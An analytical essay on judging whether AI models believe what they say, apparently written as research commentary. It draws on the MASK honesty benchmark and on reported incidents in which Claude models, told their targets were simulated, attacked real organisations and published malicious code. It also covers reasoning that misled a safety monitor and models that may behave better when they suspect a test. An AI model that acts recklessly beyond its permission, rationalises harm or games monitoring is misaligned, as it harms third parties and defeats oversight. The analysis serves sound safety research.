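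Elsewhere, the MASK benchmark relies on a model's consistent answers as evidence of its beliefs. Those answers may be poor evidence if the model misleads everyone who asks. If the model that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained on wrong answers gave the same wrong answer every time, MASK would classify it as honestly mistaken, even when it assigned more probability to the correct answer.

MASK could also count an answer as a lie when it wasn't one. It compares an answer given under pressure with answers from other conversations, and the pressure may have changed what the model believed. To check for this, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers with a question that was designed to remove the pressure and asked whether what it had said was true. Its replies agreed with MASK's scoring 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o had usually not changed its mind, though it might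 instead have answered differently because the question took it out of its role.

MASK does not check in each case whether the model intends to deceive anyone, because Ren and colleagues built that intention into the scenarios. Some prompts ask for material that would mislead people other than the user. A model that writes it is rather like a ghostwriter, and one might call it an accomplice to a lie rather than a liar. That affects whether "lie" is the right word, but not whether the model said something it disbelieved.

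Consistent answers are therefore good evidence of belief when the subject has no reason to mislead the questioner, but they do not show that the subject relies on the belief when doing anything other than answering questions. The models that Slocum and colleagues prompted gave consistent answers about implanted facts, then abandoned those answers when challenged.

### Real systems that looked like a test

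Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had taken harmful actions against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The company later found a fourth case. In each case, the model was given a fictional target and told it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access, and the systems it reached were real. An important question in interpreting these incidents is whether the models really believed their instructions.

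We can read such a case in three ways. The model may have believed that the systems were real and carried on anyway, so any claim it made that they were simulated was insincere. It may have made a reasonable mistake by believing its instructions, as the traveller believed her timetable. Or it may have made an unreasonable mistake by continuing to believe its instructions despite contrary evidence it encountered during the task. The traveller would make the same kind of mistake if she still trusted the timetable after watching the 21:10 pull out with "last train" on the front.

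An interpreter who presumes accuracy will say the model believed the systems were real. One who presumes reasonableness will at first say it believed they were simulated, but will have to say it believed they were real once the evidence against a simulation is strong enough. Neither can conclude from the presumption alone that the mistake was unreasonable. As with the false reports about the Kansas vote, an interpreter has to find out how this particular subject reasons to conclude that.

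Anthropic at first favoured the explanation that Claude had made a reasonable mistake. In its July report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), it wrote that Claude acted "under the false belief" that everything it could reach was part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, withdrew this explanation. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It found that the models were biased, because they tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and reckless, because they were willing to risk harm to complete the task.

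Most of what the models said about their beliefs was in their chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working, and there are independent reasons not to take this text at face value. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that in about 8% of training episodes, an error exposed the chain of thought of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the system that judged its behaviour. Such training can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable, regardless of what leads it to act.

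### Two easier cases

The incidents involved different models, and no single interpretation fits them all. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the record and inserted questions, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but also 75% of the time that it had permission. It correctly believed that the company was real but mistakenly believed that the exercise gave it permission.

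The model's behaviour supports this. Anthropic reran it from points in the record, with and without changes to what it saw. In the unchanged reruns, it acted on the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a record of the company's registration made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model already thought the company was real. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23%. The model's belief that it had permission was unreasonable, because it rested on little more than a matching name and being able to reach the site.

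An unreleased research model probably did believe it was in a simulation. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a full replica. Much later it recognised a real company's name and stopped. In reruns from that point, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement that the company was real at the start of its reasoning. If the model had known the truth throughout, it should not have reacted so strongly to that statement.

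Anthropic also asked this model whether its reasoning had been biased, and it admitted at least some bias every time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the question described the bias and invited the model to agree. Stronger evidence is that when Anthropic replayed the testing period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, even though most of what it had observed suggested otherwise.

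### Claude Mythos 5

The hardest case is Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public code library used by programmers. Early on, it noticed that a website seemed to belong to the real internet, and wrote that publishing the software there would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation, and barely reconsidered.

Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result the original had received, one at a time. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In its original reasoning, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet, had attributed 72% to the simulation, and had not considered the question for the other 27%.

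This comparison does not show bias by itself, because the copies had not seen the instructions. Someone who has good reason to think she is on a film set should interpret a policeman differently from someone who has just walked in. Suppose the instructions make the odds 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each result is four times as likely to come from a real system. After one result, the odds still favour a simulation by about 25 to 1, so explaining that result away is reasonable. After ten independent results, the odds favour a real system by more than 10,000 to 1. One could defend the model's reasoning on the grounds that the results were not independent, since a simulation good enough to fake one might fake them all. But a replica of the whole internet is so hard to build that the model should have given it a very low probability from the start.

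The change in the model's answers over time is better evidence of an unreasonable mistake. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model settled on its plan, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The figure then fell to about 15%, and later almost to zero, while evidence that the systems were real accumulated. A reasonable subject would have acknowledged the possibility more often as the evidence grew. The figure rose again, to about 30 or 40%, after the software running the model condensed its record for the second time, which suggests that the model's previous commitments had been influencing its answers.

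Other results suggest that Mythos 5 may not have been sincere. When Anthropic described its question as a private note that no operator would read, the model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time instead of 13%. If it simply believed in the simulation, it should not have mattered who was reading. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and reduced it to 1 or 2%.

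Two contradictory answers can both be honest if the model's belief changes between them, so Anthropic is too quick to infer that at least one cannot be an honest report of the model's beliefs. People often talk themselves into a belief when they have to defend what they are doing. Under MASK's rules, a model whose answers vary this much has no belief on the matter, so it can't be lying about it.

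Tools for reading the model's activations gave similarly mixed results. One tool describes activations in ordinary sentences. It indicated that the systems were real at 44 of the 234 steps where the model called them simulated. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's descriptions sometimes contain fabrications. An earlier Anthropic assessment found that Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them, but the model could know that an action breaks the rules of an exercise and still believe that it is in an exercise.

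### How sure it had to be

Mythos 5's actions were weak evidence of what it believed. Anthropic changed the results the model saw just before it committed to its plan. When those results contained stronger signs that the system was real, the model noted that the target might be real 88% of the time, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time in either case. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of reruns.

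If Mythos 5 had been certain all along that the systems were real, it would have learned nothing new from this statement. Its reaction therefore counts against that reading but doesn't refute it, since the statement may instead have removed an excuse. A simpler explanation is that Mythos 5 would go ahead unless it was very sure that a system was real. If its threshold was 95%, say, it would have done the same thing whether its credence was 0.1 or 0.9, so evidence could change what it believed and said without changing what it did. On this explanation, it may have had no outright belief either way for much of the task, and a large part of its fault was how much risk it would accept. We would have to decide between the three readings before calling it a liar, but not before calling it reckless.

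Interpreters who accept a stated belief too readily can miss serious harm. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 record through a language-model monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning in the record led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

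These cases are still disputed. Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning. It has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

A related dispute concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. If they do realise it, their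 good behaviour shows little about what they would do when they thought nobody was watching.

Anthropic's attempts to recreate the incidents in simulation have a related limitation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of the runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so these runs can't show whether they would unreasonably believe the same thing on the real internet.

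### Evidence that would decide between the readings

To find out whether a mistake was reasonable, we need a judge with the same evidence as the model but no interest in the outcome. This could be a copy of the model that sees the same instructions and all the results up to some point, but doesn't see the model's reasoning and has no task to complete. A copy might share the model's bias, so people who know how networks behave should also judge the same material.

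To find out whether the model believed what it said, we need evidence that doesn't depend on its statements about the simulation. Researchers could train a probe on ordinary cases in which the model plainly knows whether a system is real, and apply it to the incident. They should also check that altering the activations the probe reads changes what the model does next. They could also ask the model for predictions that have no obvious bearing on whether to continue, such as how quickly a distant server will reply or whether an obscure website exists. A model that believes it is in a replica should expect gaps and shortcuts that the real internet would not have.

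| Evidence | If it believed the systems were real | If its mistake was reasonable | If its mistake was unreasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the disinterested copy and experts | real | simulated | real |
| Probe reading during the task | real | simulated | simulated |
| Unrelated predictions | suit the real internet | suit a replica | suit a replica |

If the probe and the predictions point to an intermediate credence, none of the three readings is quite right. If they point to an unreasonable mistake, researchers could test whether the model's goal caused it by telling a copy that only real systems count towards the task. If the same results now convince the copy that the systems are real, it is believing what suits its goal. If it still thinks they are simulated, it is just bad at judging the evidence.

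Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 record, so outsiders can already run part of this test. They can remove the model's reasoning, give experts the instructions and the results in order, and ask them at what point they would have stopped believing in the simulation.
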